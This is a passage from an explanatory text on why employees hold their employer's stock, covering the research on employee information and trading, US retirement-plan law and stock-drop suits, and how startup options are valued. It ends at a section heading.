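Suppose a survey finds that employees expect more from their company's stock than outsiders do. The job might have made them optimistic, but people who already believed in the company are also more likely to apply, and those who lose faith in it are more likely to leave.

Selection of this kind can have a large effect. For example, potential recruits to a company might forecast an average return of 8% a year on its stock, which is correct, with a standard deviation of 5 points across their forecasts. If only the more optimistic half apply, the average applicant expects 12%. The new staff then overestimate the return by 4 points, even though nobody has changed their forecast or been influenced by management.

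Selection therefore explains the new employees' optimism but doesn't make it accurate. Their forecasts would be right on average only if the people who expected more of the company also knew more about it. The cause still matters for predicting what would change employees' minds. If working at the company causes the optimism, it should grow after people join and fade after they leave, whereas if selection causes it, employees should be as optimistic on their first day as they are later. To tell which is right, researchers would have to survey the same people before, during and after their employment.

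The existing surveys offer only hints. Caramelli and Carberry found no relationship between French employees' intention to leave and their preference for employer stock. They should have found one if the employees who thought badly of the stock were usually the ones preparing to quit, though wanting to own a stock isn't the same as forecasting its return.

Employees may also praise the stock to express loyalty, without believing what they say. The British data give little support to this. More committed employees were only slightly more likely to call the stock safer than a fund (correlation 0.08) or to both see and expect a price rise (0.07). However, the survey ran through a plan administrator, and employees might answer their manager differently.

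A sincere forecast can turn out wrong without being biased. An employee who expects 8% from a stock with 40% volatility will usually miss by a wide margin, but her misses should balance out over time. Her forecasts are biased if they err in a way that someone could have predicted. Egan and colleagues found predictable errors in workers' inferred forecasts for the market. When workers raised their forecasts, returns tended to fall short of them, which suggests that the workers overreacted to news. This was true even of workers in the financial sector. The workers were not too optimistic on average, since their average forecast over the decade was slightly below the actual return.

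Studies that compare employees' numerical forecasts for their own company's stock with its later returns are hard to find, even among recent surveys. Pendleton and Robinson recorded only the direction employees expected and did not check it against later prices. Detecting an average overestimate of 4 points in stocks like the pump maker's, after adjusting for market movements, would take about 340 yearly forecasts, each for a different company or year. Questioning more employees at the same company wouldn't help much, because they would all be forecasting the same return. Following 70 companies for five years would provide enough forecasts.

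## Whether employees' trades and departures predict their employer's stock returns

Researchers have far more data on what employees did than on what they forecast. If employees have private information, their trades and departures should predict how their company's stock does.

### Why an informed employee might hold more

In Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp's model, described earlier, an employee who studies her own pay, which here is a bonus, also learns about her employer's stock. She then chooses her investments and decides how hard to work before receiving her pay and investment returns.

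In the numerical example, the company's fortunes account for about 96% of the variance in her bonus, so studying the bonus teaches her almost as much about the stock. She can learn enough to cut the variance of the bonus by 55%. That cuts the variance of the stock, as she sees it, by 53%, and its volatility from 30% to 21%, close to the market's 20%. She then buys according to this rule:

holding = (expected return − safe rate) / (risk aversion × remaining variance) − allowance for job risk

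With a perfectly safe income and no chance to learn, an employee would hold equal amounts of her employer's stock and the market fund. Job risk reduces her holding of the stock. When she can learn, the first term of the rule more than doubles, which is why her holding roughly doubles. Learning has a mixed effect on the second term, because she is less uncertain about her pay but also works hard more often, so more of her income depends on the company.

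The size of the result depends on the stock's expected return. In the example, this is 18 percentage points above the safe rate, compared with 8 points for the market, even though the two returns are uncorrelated. Under the capital asset pricing model, a stock uncorrelated with the market should earn only the safe rate. The first term of the rule would then average zero, however much the employee had learned. In the model, she would still buy after good news and sell after bad news, but she would have no reason to hold a large amount all the time. Because of her job risk, she would on average want to short the stock.

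She must also learn things that the price doesn't already reflect, and judge correctly how much they matter. An employee who wrongly believed she was well informed would buy just as much, but the stock wouldn't do unusually well afterward.

### What happens after employees buy stock or exercise options

The best-known evidence that ordinary employees know something about their employer's future stock returns comes from employee stock purchase plans. Babenko and Sen (2016), in *Do Nonexecutive Employees Have Valuable Information?*, ranked companies by how much stock their employees bought through these plans. Stocks of companies in the top quarter outperformed those in the bottom quarter by 10% in the year after purchase.

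In an earlier version, *Do non-executive employees have information?*, Babenko and Sen (2010) studied 411 large and mid-sized US companies. Each June from 2003 to 2008, they used public annual reports to rank the companies by the shares issued through the plan as a fraction of all shares, then followed the stocks for a year. After allowing for market risk, company size and valuation, they found a gap in returns of 0.75% a month, or 9% a year.

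The estimate of this gap has a wide margin of error, from about 1.5% to 16.5% a year. Returns also didn't rise steadily with employee purchases, since companies in the second-lowest quarter by purchases did better than those in the second-highest. Almost all of the gap came from good returns at the companies whose employees had bought the most. Stocks in the lowest quarter did about as well as their risk would predict, so low purchases did not predict poor returns.

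Buying stock might make employees work harder and so raise the price. Babenko and Sen tested this by splitting each company's participation into predictable and unexpected parts. Only the unexpected part was clearly related to later returns. If effort explained the relationship, the predictable part should matter too, because the effort of people who always join should also help the company. Top managers don't seem to account for the result, because purchases predicted returns in plans open to all employees but not in plans meant mostly for management. The relationship was also stronger at smaller companies and those followed by fewer analysts, where employees are more likely to know things that investors don't.

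A harder problem is that companies with popular plans may share some lasting trait that also raised their returns, since about 80% of the variation in participation was between companies rather than from year to year within them. Babenko and Sen found a clear relationship between participation and returns at companies where participation fluctuated a lot, and a weaker, statistically insignificant one where it was steady. This supports the information explanation but doesn't rule out a lasting trait.

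Employees could have picked up useful information from their daily work. Companies with high employee stock purchases were less likely to break a run of rising earnings, and their sales later grew faster. But Babenko and Sen note that companies with purchase plans tend to hold regular meetings between staff and top management. Some of the information may therefore come from executives, who can mislead employees, as Enron's did.

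Researchers have also tested whether employees' stock option exercises predict returns. Someone who exercises an option early gives up the chance to see how the price moves before deciding, so she probably doesn't expect it to rise soon. Huddart and Lang (2003), in *Information distribution within firms*, studied the exercises of more than 50,000 employees at seven companies. After they adjusted for other influences on exercise, the stock returned 10% more over the next six months when exercise had been low than when it had been high. Junior employees' decisions predicted returns at least as well as those of senior staff. In Babenko and Sen's larger sample, companies whose employees exercised more options also had lower returns afterward.

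The study's 50,000 employees provide fewer than 50,000 independent tests, because everyone at the same company faces the same stock price. The study also did not identify what the employees knew. Kasznik argued that researchers should tie such trades to particular news, and Vacca (2026) set out to answer this objection in *Insider trading with options*.

Vacca studied Finnish employees who used their own money to buy call options, which pay off if a stock rises. Between 1995 and 2014, 890 employees at 43 companies made 4,091 purchases of options on their employer's stock. Vacca compared the stock's return in the week after each purchase with the market's, and did the same when employees bought options on other companies' stocks.

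| Call options bought | Average return of the stock over the next week, relative to the market |
|---|---|
| On the current employer's stock | +0.64% |
| On the current employer's stock, in the week before an earnings announcement | about +1.5% |
| On a customer or supplier, within a group of companies linked to Nokia | +0.58% |
| On an unrelated company's stock | +0.04% |
| On a former employer's stock | -0.11% |

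Employees had an advantage only where they could plausibly have inside knowledge, and they lost it when they left the company. A talent for picking stocks should have helped them with unrelated companies too. Employees also made 142 purchases just before their employer's stock rose by more than 10% on news other than earnings, but only 68 before it fell that far. Blind enthusiasm would not produce such a difference unless rises were much more common than falls, and purchases of options on other companies were about as frequent before rises as before falls.

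However, these buyers were unusual. Just under 2% of the employees in the data bought such options, and the ordinary staff among them typically held the options for about five weeks. Some buyers may have broken Finnish law, which bans trading on important non-public information. Half of all the purchases were followed by a gain of less than 0.1% relative to the market, and a minority of large gains pulled up the average.

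### Departures, hires and reviews

An employee who thinks her company is in trouble can sell her shares or look for another job. For *Information Dispersion Across Employees and Stock Returns*, Agrawal, Hacamo and Hu (2020) collected the job histories of more than a million people from LinkedIn. They counted how many employees left and joined companies in the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies, each month from 1985 to 2016, then compared the companies' stock returns in the following month.

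The 25% of companies with the lowest net departures had stock returns 0.42% a month (about 5% a year) higher than the 25% with the highest, after adjustment for risk. Departures predicted returns better than hires did, presumably because current employees know more than applicants. Movements of engineers, scientists and middle managers predicted returns, but those of finance staff, office administrators and consultants did not. Among companies that had listed within the previous three years, the gap was about 1.1% a month.

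Agrawal and colleagues also looked for what the employees might have noticed. High net departures preceded higher operating expenses and lower earnings, but had little relationship with revenue. For example, an engineer may see that a product is behind schedule and will need more money long before the delay shows up in the accounts. Stock analysts overestimated the next earnings of companies that were losing staff, which suggests that investors had missed the same problem. The extra returns faded after about three months but did not reverse. They would have reversed if the departures had only scared investors temporarily.

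Workers might also leave because well-informed executives decide to cut jobs. LinkedIn histories show when people left but not whether they chose to. Agrawal and colleagues argue against this explanation on the grounds that executives' trades in their own company's stock didn't follow the pattern expected if it were true. They also surveyed people in the data, and 169 who had left a company rated the importance of its future prospects to their decision at 4.39 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.62 for personal circumstances. This is consistent with employees acting on what they knew about the company, but only 16% of those contacted for the whole survey replied, and people may prefer to remember an old decision as foresight. *Information of employee decisions and stock returns in the Korean stock market* (2023) also cautions that LinkedIn users are not typical workers and that they report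 their own histories.

Employees also rate their companies on websites such as Glassdoor. Green, Huang and colleagues (2019), whose work Vacca cites, found that companies whose ratings had improved later outperformed those whose ratings had fallen. A rise in ratings could reflect knowledge of the company's prospects, but it could also reflect better treatment of staff, which might itself improve results. Employees' answers to a question about the business outlook test for such knowledge more directly than satisfaction ratings do, and they also predict returns. Yet managers don't seem to use these answers in their earnings forecasts or personal trades, so employees may know things about the business that its managers don't.

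### Evidence that employees are poorly informed

Døskeland and Hvide (2011), in *Do Individual Investors Have Asymmetric Information Based on Work Experience?*, tested whether people understand the stocks of the industry they work in, as they often feel they do. They used every stock trade that individual Norwegians made on the Oslo exchange from 1996 to 2005, except trades in shares of people's current and previous employers. Even without those shares, investors held 11% of their portfolios in their own industry, about 7 percentage points more than the industry's share of the market, although their jobs already depended on that industry.

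In the month after investors bought a stock in their own industry, it returned 1.28% less than randomly chosen stocks of similar size and valuation from other industries. Over longer periods, the stocks in their industry that investors sold returned about 4% a year more than the ones they bought, but the difference was smaller and not statistically significant after adjusting for risk. Investors with at least 16 years of education did no better. Døskeland and Hvide think overconfidence is the most likely explanation.

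The study left out employer stock, so it does not contradict the evidence that employees know something about their own company. It is consistent with Vacca's comparison, in which employees had no advantage with unrelated companies. But it shows that feeling knowledgeable is a poor guide to picking stocks. An oil worker who buys shares in a rival may feel as confident as one who has seen a promising test well at her own company.

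Other studies did look at employer stock and found losses. Vacca cites an estimate that Taiwanese employees gave up 5% a year by investing heavily in their employer instead of diversifying. He also cites Hvide and Nielsen's study of Norwegian employees, whose trades in their employer's stock underperformed the market in the first two weeks but showed some signs of useful information over longer periods.

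Companies whose 401(k) plans hold a lot of employer stock do not have better returns than other companies. David Blanchett compared the two groups in a 2013 study for the investment research firm Morningstar. According to NCEO's *Employer Stock in 401(k) Plans Associated with Poorer Company Performance*, a portfolio with 50% in employer stock underperformed by an average of 3.75% a year, a result just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

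Most of this shortfall had little to do with employees' judgment. PLANSPONSOR's *Company Stock in 401(k)s Bad for the Bottom Line?* attributes it mainly to the kinds of companies whose employees held a lot of employer stock. Their stocks tended to have a beta below 1, so they lagged when the market rose, and the companies tended to be large at a time when small companies' stocks returned more. BenefitsPRO, a trade publication, likewise reports that employer stock made up at least 40% of plan assets at 17% of large companies but only 2% of the smallest. Some underperformance remained after Blanchett adjusted for these and other factors. The result therefore does not support the idea that employees with a lot of employer stock had good information, but it is only weak evidence that their judgment was worse than average.

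### Employees who turn down discounted stock

Many employees don't buy their employer's stock even at a discount, which suggests that employees are not generally eager to own it. Babenko and Sen (2014), in *Money Left on the Table*, found that only 30% of employees joined purchase plans in which they could resell the shares immediately for a sure profit. The average employee stood to gain $3,079 a year. Engelhardt and Madrian (2004), in *Employee Stock Purchase Plans*, found that many employees at a health services company with about 30,000 staff did not join its plan.

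Employees were more likely to join if they were better educated, knew more about stocks, had less trouble finding the money and made fewer mistakes in valuing investments. In a 2009 survey that Babenko and Sen used in their earlier paper, average participation was 24% among hourly workers and 38% among managers. If enthusiasm for the company were the main reason to join, financial knowledge should matter much less.

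The same inertia can leave people with too much employer stock in one plan and none in another. Dana built up 60% of her retirement account in her company's stock by doing nothing. Doing nothing also means she misses the chance to buy the stock at 15% off, because to join the purchase plan she would have to fill in a form and accept a smaller paycheck for several months.

Employees who join a stock purchase plan are often after the discount. Fidelity, which administers such plans, found that nearly 40% of participants sold all their shares within 90 days in plans with a 15% discount, compared with 25% in plans with a 5% discount (BenefitsPRO, 2016). Babenko and Sen (2010) estimated that participants gained 15% of their investment from the discount, 10% from the right to buy at the lower of two prices and 7.5% from employees' information advantage. About three-quarters of the gain therefore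 required no knowledge of the company's future.

### How the results can fit together

A large group's choices can be informative even when each member knows very little, because most of the personal circumstances that affect individual decisions, such as a new baby or a large credit card bill, cancel out across the group. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, and 52% of a company's employees join its purchase plan before a good year but only 48% before a bad one. Seeing one employee join should raise an outsider's estimate of the chance of a good year from 50% to 52%. Learning that 520 out of 1,000 employees joined should raise it from 50% to 96%.

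Total participation predicts returns best if employees decide independently. When they copy each other, as Ouimet and Tate found they do to some extent, an outsider learns less from the total than the number of employees would suggest. Employees gain little from the total because they don't see it when they decide. Dana knows that she has joined, but she doesn't know whether participation across the company is unusually high that year until the annual report comes out.

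Changes in employees' behavior can also carry information that the level of their holdings doesn't. Because employees rarely revise their 401(k) allocations, the allocations mostly reflect old decisions, so it is not surprising that they did not predict returns. Departures are new decisions, and in the stock purchase plans, unexpected participation predicted returns.

These signals also come from different employees. Purchase plans attract employees who understand stocks, while 401(k) accounts include many who have never thought about them. Employees who leave are probably those with the least faith in the company and the best offers elsewhere. Freeman (2018), in *The Role of Employee Stock Purchase Plans*, found that workers at a multinational company who joined its purchase plan were less inclined to leave and did less job hunting. A fall in participation might therefore partly reflect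 more employees preparing to leave.

If employees who see trouble coming tend to quit, the remaining staff become more optimistic on average as the company's prospects get worse. A survey of current staff would leave out the useful information in those departures.

The advantages that researchers have found are short-lived. Vacca measured his over a week, and the advantage from departures faded in about three months. Most of the predictive power of purchase plans came within two years, according to NCEO's *New Research on ESPPs*, which summarizes another early version of Babenko and Sen's work. Dana, by contrast, needs nearly 6 extra percentage points of return every year to justify keeping 60% of her wealth in the pump maker's stock. If she learned that orders were rising, she might have good reason to hold more of it until the market found out, and then sell.

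## How law, litigation and education changed holdings in US retirement plans

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which governs most private US retirement plans, set the 10% limit on employer stock in traditional pension funds. Congress exempted individual-account plans, which were then mostly profit-sharing plans and ESOPs, because ESOPs were meant to hold employer stock. Congress authorized the 401(k) in 1978, and the first one opened in 1981, according to Purcell. Choi and colleagues (2005) explain that nobody expected 401(k) plans to replace pensions, and that Congress never extended the limit to them.

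The only rule protecting 401(k) savers was weak. A plan without an ESOP could not require workers to put more than 10% of their own contributions into employer stock. Workers could still invest as much as they liked in it, and the employer could pay its whole match in stock. A company that combined its 401(k) with an ESOP was exempt from the 10% rule.

ERISA also makes the people who run a plan its fiduciaries. They must act only in the members' interest, invest as a prudent person would, diversify the investments and follow the plan's documents. These duties conflict in a plan built around employer stock. Suppose Dana's pump maker has an ESOP and loses its largest customer. The plan documents require the fiduciaries to keep buying the stock, but a prudent investor might stop. ERISA exempts ESOP fiduciaries from the duty to diversify but doesn't specify what prudence still requires of them.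 The fiduciaries are often company executives, so they may also learn of the loss before the public does.

### The reforms of 2002 and 2006

By August 2005, members of Congress had introduced at least 21 bills on employer stock in 401(k) plans. Eighteen would have let workers sell the stock sooner. Five would have capped it at 20% of the assets, but none of those came to a vote. One senator's bill, which also did not come to a vote, would have made a company stop adding its stock to an account that was more than 30% employer stock until the worker signed a form acknowledging the risk.

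Congress first dealt with blackouts, when a plan freezes workers' accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 normally requires a plan to give workers 30 days' notice of a freeze lasting more than three business days. It also generally bars executives and directors from trading the company's shares while at least half of the participants are frozen out. Under the notice rule, Enron would have had to warn workers by about September 26, 2001, when its stock was at $27. But only a small part of the stock's decline came during the freeze.

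The Pension Protection Act of 2006 gave workers the right to sell listed employer stock, with a three-year wait for shares the employer had contributed. Most workers received this right in stages for shares that employers had contributed before 2007, a third of the shares each year. Employers must tell workers about the right 30 days before it begins. Account statements must warn that having more than 20% in one company may leave a worker poorly diversified.

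The right to diversify generally doesn't cover stand-alone ESOPs or companies whose shares have no public market. In the discussion published with Choi and colleagues' study, the economist Robert Gordon described how workers at United Airlines accepted large wage cuts in 1994 in return for stock in an ESOP that they could not diversify. They lost everything after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A company could still set up a plan like that today.

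Dana has had the right to sell her matched shares for years and has never used it. Another provision of the 2006 act matters more for workers like her. It encouraged employers to enroll workers automatically and protected employers that put workers' money into a suitable diversified fund when the workers made no choice.

### What workers recovered in court

Workers at Enron, WorldCom and Lucent brought what lawyers call stock-drop suits against the people who ran their retirement plans, arguing that a prudent fiduciary would have stopped buying their employer's stock or warned workers about it.

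Enron's insurers agreed to pay $85 million in 2004, about 6.5% of the $1.3 billion loss cited in the Senate. Later settlements, including money from the former plan administrator and from Enron's bankruptcy, brought the total to roughly $265 million, about a fifth of the loss. WorldCom's workers received about $50 million. Lucent settled for $69 million, around 8% of the $900 million that company stock in its plan had reportedly lost. Legal fees came out of these sums.

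The percentages are low partly because an insurance policy has a limit and a bankrupt company has little else to pay with. The workers also had no claim to the whole loss. If a stock falls from $80 to $10, and a prudent fiduciary would have acted at $30, the fiduciary's mistake cost at most $20 a share.

### Why stock-drop suits are hard to win

For nearly two decades, courts presumed that ESOP fiduciaries acted prudently in holding employer stock. The presumption came from *Moench v. Robertson* (1995), in which an employee of a failed New Jersey bank company sued the committee that had kept buying the company's stock as the price collapsed. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia established the presumption but allowed the case to continue. Other courts adopted it, and some made it very hard to rebut. According to the New York Law Journal's *ERISA Presumption of Prudence in Stock Drop*,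 the appeals court in New York required workers to show that the company had been in a "dire situation" that the plan's founder could not have foreseen. Judges dismissed many suits on this basis before the workers could see any internal documents.

The Supreme Court rejected the presumption of prudence for fiduciaries of employee stock ownership plans (ESOPs) in 2014, in a case against the bank Fifth Third. Winston & Strawn's *Supreme Court Rejects Special Presumption of Prudence for ESOP Fiduciaries* (2014) reports that the bank's stock had lost 74% of its value, and that workers accused the fiduciaries of ignoring signs that it was overpriced and too risky. The justices held unanimously that ESOP fiduciaries owe the same duty of prudence as other fiduciaries, except that they need not diversify (SCOTUSblog, *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer*). To sue, workers no longer had to claim that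 the company was close to collapse.

The Court replaced the presumption with two other obstacles, so the ruling helped workers less than it first appeared to. One obstacle applies when workers say that public information should have alerted the fiduciaries. The Court reasoned that fiduciaries can generally trust the market price of a listed stock because they have no reason to think they can outguess other investors. It allowed an exception for special circumstances but, as WilmerHale's *US Supreme Court Decides Closely Watched Case on ERISA "Stock Drop"* points out, did not explain what would qualify.

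The Court's reasoning fits the evidence that the market is hard to beat, but it leaves out the main reason not to hold a single stock, which is the risk of being undiversified. In the earlier example, the pump maker's stock was worth only 51 cents on the dollar to someone who owned nothing else and held it for ten years, even though the market had priced it correctly. Workers can't sue an ESOP over that risk, because ERISA excuses its fiduciaries from diversifying. They have to argue that the stock was mispriced, which is much harder to prove than that it was risky.

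The other obstacle applies when workers claim that the fiduciaries had inside information. Selling the plan's shares would have helped the workers most, but selling on inside information is illegal because it passes the loss to whoever buys the shares. Under *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014), the duty of prudence never requires a fiduciary to break the law. Workers therefore have to name a legal step the fiduciaries could have taken, such as announcing the bad news or buying no more stock. They must also plausibly claim that a prudent fiduciary wouldn't have expected that step to do the plan more harm than good.

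To see why that is difficult, suppose a plan holds $100 million of employer stock and buys another $1 million a month. The fiduciaries know of a problem that makes the stock worth 20% less than its price, and the public will find out in six months. If they say nothing and keep buying, the plan spends $6 million on shares worth $4.8 million, overpaying by $1.2 million. If they stop buying, investors may notice, guess that something is wrong and overreact. Suppose the stock ends up 2% lower than the bad news justifies, and stays there. The plan then loses an extra $1.6 million on its existing shares, which would otherwise be worth $80 million. A prudent fiduciary could worry about that loss, and under the Court's test that may be enough to defeat the suit.

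The $20 million fall in the value of the existing shares doesn't count for or against disclosing now, because it happens whether the news comes out now or later. Disclosure causes this loss only if the news might otherwise have stayed secret or stopped mattering, though defendants often treat it as a harm of disclosure.

In *Amgen v. Harris* (2016), workers at the drug company Amgen argued that its fiduciaries should have removed the company's stock from the plan's menu. An appeals court thought this plausible. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling without hearing oral argument. It held that the workers' complaint did not contain enough facts to show that removal would have met the Fifth Third test. Lawyers had disagreed about which side gained from the Fifth Third decision, and *Employee Retirement Income Security Act*, a legal note on the Amgen ruling, concluded that defendants did.

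Later that year, another appeals court dismissed a suit by BP workers over the fall in the company's shares after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The court held that workers must propose an action so clearly beneficial that no prudent fiduciary could expect it to do more harm than good, according to Justia's *Whitley v. BP, P.L.C* (2016). The workers had proposed freezing purchases of the shares and disclosing the problems, but the court accepted neither proposal.

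IBM's workers did better in *Jander*, where they claimed that the plan's fiduciaries knew that IBM's microchip business was worth far less than its accounts showed. IBM was trying to sell the business, so the truth was bound to come out. In 2018 the appeals court in New York let the case proceed, reasoning that a prudent fiduciary would know that hiding such a problem for longer tends to make investors' eventual reaction worse. The Supreme Court sent the case back in 2020 without deciding whether this was right, the appeals court reinstated its ruling, and IBM settled for $4.75 million in 2021. The case remains unusual, and in 2022 another appeals court dismissed a similar suit by workers at Johnson & Johnson over what the company knew about asbestos in its talc.

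Some companies have reduced their legal risk by hiring an outside firm to manage the plan's company stock fund. An outside manager has no inside information to act on and can rely on the market price to reflect public information. Boeing had done this before its 737 MAX crashes, and it won the suit that followed. In 2025 the Supreme Court's decision in *Cunningham v. Cornell University* made it easier to sue under ERISA over plans' payments to service providers, but it did not change the test for stock-drop suits.

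### What workers did when they could sell

The 2006 reform was based on the assumption that workers would diversify if they could. Choi and colleagues had already tested this at five companies that were paying, or had recently paid, their match in employer stock and restricting its sale. Some companies let workers sell more as they grew older or stayed longer, and others dropped their restrictions. The table shows the share of workers' match accounts that stayed in employer stock.

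| Company | What workers could sell | What stayed in employer stock |
|---|---|---|
| A | From 2002, 25% at age 45, 50% at 50 and everything at 55 | 76% at age 56; at least 64% at every age up to 65 |
| B | After ten years' service, 25% at age 50, 50% at 55 and 75% at 60 | Rarely under 90% between ages 50 and 65 |
| C | 50% after ten years in the plan; everything at age 60 after five years | More than 90% for most workers |
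| D | Everything, from early 2002 | 84% nearly two years later |
| E | Everything, from mid-2002 | 90% for workers under 50 and over 80% for older ones, about 18 months later |

Companies D and E kept paying the match in stock, so a worker who sold everything once would soon have owned some again, but this can explain only a small part of the result. Suppose a worker at company D sold all $10,000 of her matched shares when the rule changed and received another $2,600 of stock by the end of 2003. If prices hadn't moved, employer stock would have made up about 21% of her match account rather than 84%.

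Nellie Liang, who commented on the study, suggested that some older workers might have kept the stock for tax reasons. Workers who take employer shares out of a plan at retirement can pay the lower capital gains rate on the increase in value, but pay ordinary income tax on everything they withdraw in cash. If shares that cost $20,000 are now worth $100,000, and the two tax rates differ by 10 percentage points, keeping the shares saves about $8,000. This benefit should matter most to people with large accounts and high incomes, yet at company A, workers with larger balances sold slightly more than others did. The tax rule also gives a 35-year-old little reason to bear the risk of holding the stock for another 30 years.

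### What publicity and education did

If workers kept the stock because they didn't understand the danger, the news about Enron should have changed their minds. Between October 2001 and the end of 2003, five large newspapers printed 12,047 stories mentioning Enron, WorldCom or Global Crossing, a telecommunications company that also went bankrupt. Choi and colleagues compared the daily volume of news with daily flows of money into and out of employer stock at a group of large companies. They assumed that each story's effect was greatest immediately and then faded.

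Workers at these companies had 35.9% of their 401(k) money in employer stock just before the Enron scandal broke and 25.8% by April 2003. Most of this drop came from a general fall in share prices, which made every kind of stock a smaller part of workers' accounts, rather than from selling. The proportion of workers' total stockholdings that was in employer stock barely changed as the scandal unfolded. Choi and colleagues attributed at most 2.4 percentage points of the decline to news of the scandal.

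Some workers in the sample had no employer stock to sell, or were not allowed to sell it. To account for this, Choi and colleagues assumed that all the selling had come from companies that offered the stock without restrictions, about 38% of large companies according to a survey. The effect at those companies could then have been about 6 points, which they considered an upper limit. They also tracked unrestricted money directly at two companies and found no statistically significant response at either, though the data for one began only in January 2002, after Enron had gone bankrupt.

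Workers in Houston could hardly have missed Enron's collapse. The Houston Chronicle mentioned the company in 1,122 articles in six months, and many residents must have known someone who had lost a job there. Choi and colleagues compared new plan members at a large retailer in Houston, elsewhere in Texas and outside the state. The three groups chose similar amounts of employer stock before and after the collapse. At a second retailer, workers in Texas also behaved like those elsewhere.

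Liang did not think this proved that workers can't learn, because Enron was an extreme case of fraud, and a worker at an honest company might reasonably see it as little evidence about her own employer. She wrote that economists would have been alarmed if stories about Amazon's and eBay's success had made people buy more of their employer's stock. Her point about fraud is fair, but workers had a reason to sell even if they didn't fear fraud. Many already thought before Enron that their employer's stock was safer than a fund, and according to Choi and colleagues, John Hancock's surveys found little change afterward.

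Her other objection is stronger. Only about one account in six had any transfer in 2002, so workers who changed their minds might have taken months or years to act, and a study of daily trading would miss most of them. Comparing new members avoids this problem, because they had to choose at the time. But it can only detect a difference between Texas and the rest of the country, so it would miss a slight increase in caution shared by workers everywhere.

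Choi and colleagues cite other researchers' experiments, which offered financial education to randomly chosen workers and found small effects on the workers' behavior. Other studies report larger benefits, but many compare people who attended a class with people who didn't, and those who attended may already have been planning to sell their employer's stock.

### Why holdings fell anyway

Employer stock made up about 19% of all 401(k) assets around 2001, counting plans that didn't offer it. In 2025 it made up 2% of the assets in plans run by Vanguard. These figures cover different groups of plans, but Vanguard's own records show a similar decline. Vanguard's *How America Saves* reports that the share of all its participants with more than 20% of their account in employer stock fell from 18% in 2005 to 2% in 2025. Among participants whose plan offered the stock, that share fell from 24% in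 2016 to 10% in 2025.

Workers moving money out of employer stock was not the main reason holdings fell. In 2025, 95% of Vanguard participants who managed their accounts without professional advice made no trades. They were about as passive as the workers in studies from the early 2000s, but by 2025 their employers had changed where the money went when a worker did nothing.

The share of Vanguard's plans that enrolled workers automatically rose from 10% in 2006 to 61% in 2025. The usual default investment is a target-date fund, which holds a broad mix of stocks and bonds and becomes less risky as the worker nears retirement. In 2005, 9% of participants had their whole account in a target-date fund, a balanced fund or a professionally managed portfolio, compared with 69% in 2025.

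By a rough calculation, default funds and managed accounts could explain about three-quarters of the fall in concentrated positions in employer stock, from 18% of participants in 2005 to 2% in 2025. In 2005, 91% of participants built their own portfolios, and if they held all the concentrated positions, about one in five of them had one. In 2025, only 31% built their own. If one in five of these still had a concentrated position, that would be about 6% of all participants. This calculation probably overstates the effect of the defaults, because some of the people in them would never have bought much employer stock. The remaining fall, from 6% to 2%, needs another explanation.

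A drop in the share of plans offering employer stock can't explain much of the recent decline. At Vanguard, 9% of plans offered it in 2016 and 8% in 2025. Large plans are more likely to offer it, so one in three participants still had access to it in 2025. The fall from 24% to 10% is also measured only among participants whose plan offered the stock. Changes before 2016 may have mattered more.

Employers also changed how they paid the match. Around 2001, employer stock made up 53% of assets in plans that directed the match into it, and 22% in plans that offered the stock without directing the match into it. By 2025, among Vanguard plans that offered employer stock and made employer contributions, only about one in six paid those contributions in stock. Liang thought such changes were a likely reason for the decline that Choi and colleagues could not attribute to workers' transfers.

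The 2006 law that gave workers the right to sell employer stock probably had a small direct effect. A 2003 survey of large companies found that among those offering employer stock, 78% either didn't match in it or let workers sell the matched shares freely. At these companies the law gave workers a right they already had. It may have had more effect on employers, since a company that wanted its workers to remain shareholders could no longer stop them from selling matched shares for their entire career.

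The effect of fear of lawsuits is harder to measure. Many companies loosened their selling rules soon after Enron, and Choi and colleagues suspected that bad publicity and the risk of being sued were the reasons. But William Gale, an economist who commented on their study, pointed out that lawsuits could also discourage a company from getting rid of the stock, because workers could sue if the plan sold its shares and the price then rose. He proposed protecting employers that sold gradually on a fixed schedule. The timing doesn't suggest that court rulings drove the decline after 2016, because concentrated positions kept falling after the Amgen decision made suits harder to win. Even a weak suit is expensive to defend, though, and changes that employers made years earlier would still have been reducing these positions as older workers retired.

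Target-date funds also weaken VanDerhei's argument, which Liang shared, that a match in employer stock at least moves cautious workers from bonds into shares. In 2005, Vanguard participants under 25 held an average of 57% of their accounts in stocks of any kind. By 2025, the average for that age group was 90%, most of it held through diversified funds that their employers had chosen for them.

In Vanguard plans that offer employer stock, 3% of participants still have more than 60% of their account in it, as Dana does. A new default would redirect her future contributions, but most of her $120,000 would stay in the pump maker's stock unless she decided to sell or her employer moved the existing shares.

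## How employees value stock options and private-company shares

Dana can look up the pump maker's share price and sell her shares at that price. Suppose she leaves for a startup that makes pump sensors and receives an option to buy 100,000 of its shares. The shares don't trade on an exchange, so they have no market price, and she may not be able to sell any for years. She has to estimate their value herself, and she could get it badly wrong even if she feels no loyalty to her new employer.

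### What the offer leaves out

The number of shares in an offer means little without the company's total number of shares. A grant of 100,000 shares would be 1% of a company with 10 million shares but 0.01% of a company with a billion. *Stock Options of Adhesion* (Cable, 2025) cites research by the legal scholar Yifat Aran that found a typical offer gives only the number of shares the recruit will get. It also cites a 2021 survey in which 66% of Israeli startup employees did not know what percentage of the company their options represented.

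Offers that state equity in dollars can also mislead. In an example from Carta's *Startup Equity Is Not Cash and AI Bubble Makes It Worse*, a startup valued at $60 million offers an engineer equity worth $26,000 a year. The grant is 15,000 options over four years, or 0.054% of the company. Even at the full $60 million valuation, that stake is worth about $32,000, or $8,000 a year, and the engineer still has to pay the exercise price. The $26,000 figure presumably reflects expected growth in the company's value.

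An employee's percentage of the company also shrinks when it issues new shares, which is called dilution. Luu's *Startup options v. cash* describes a man named Mayhar who got 0.4% of a company valued at $5 million. By the time it was worth $1 billion, dilution had cut his percentage to an eighth, so his stake was worth less than $500,000 instead of $4 million. Dilution didn't necessarily make him worse off, since his stake had started at $20,000 and the company may have needed the new investors' money to grow. But an employee who multiplies her current percentage by the valuation she hopes for will greatly overestimate what her stake will be worth.

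Leaving the company can force employees to decide early whether to exercise their options. They usually earn the options over four years and can hold them for up to ten, but those who quit or lose their jobs typically have 90 days to exercise them. If Dana's exercise price is $1.50, she would need $150,000, and perhaps more for tax, to buy shares that she can't sell.

### When investors collect first

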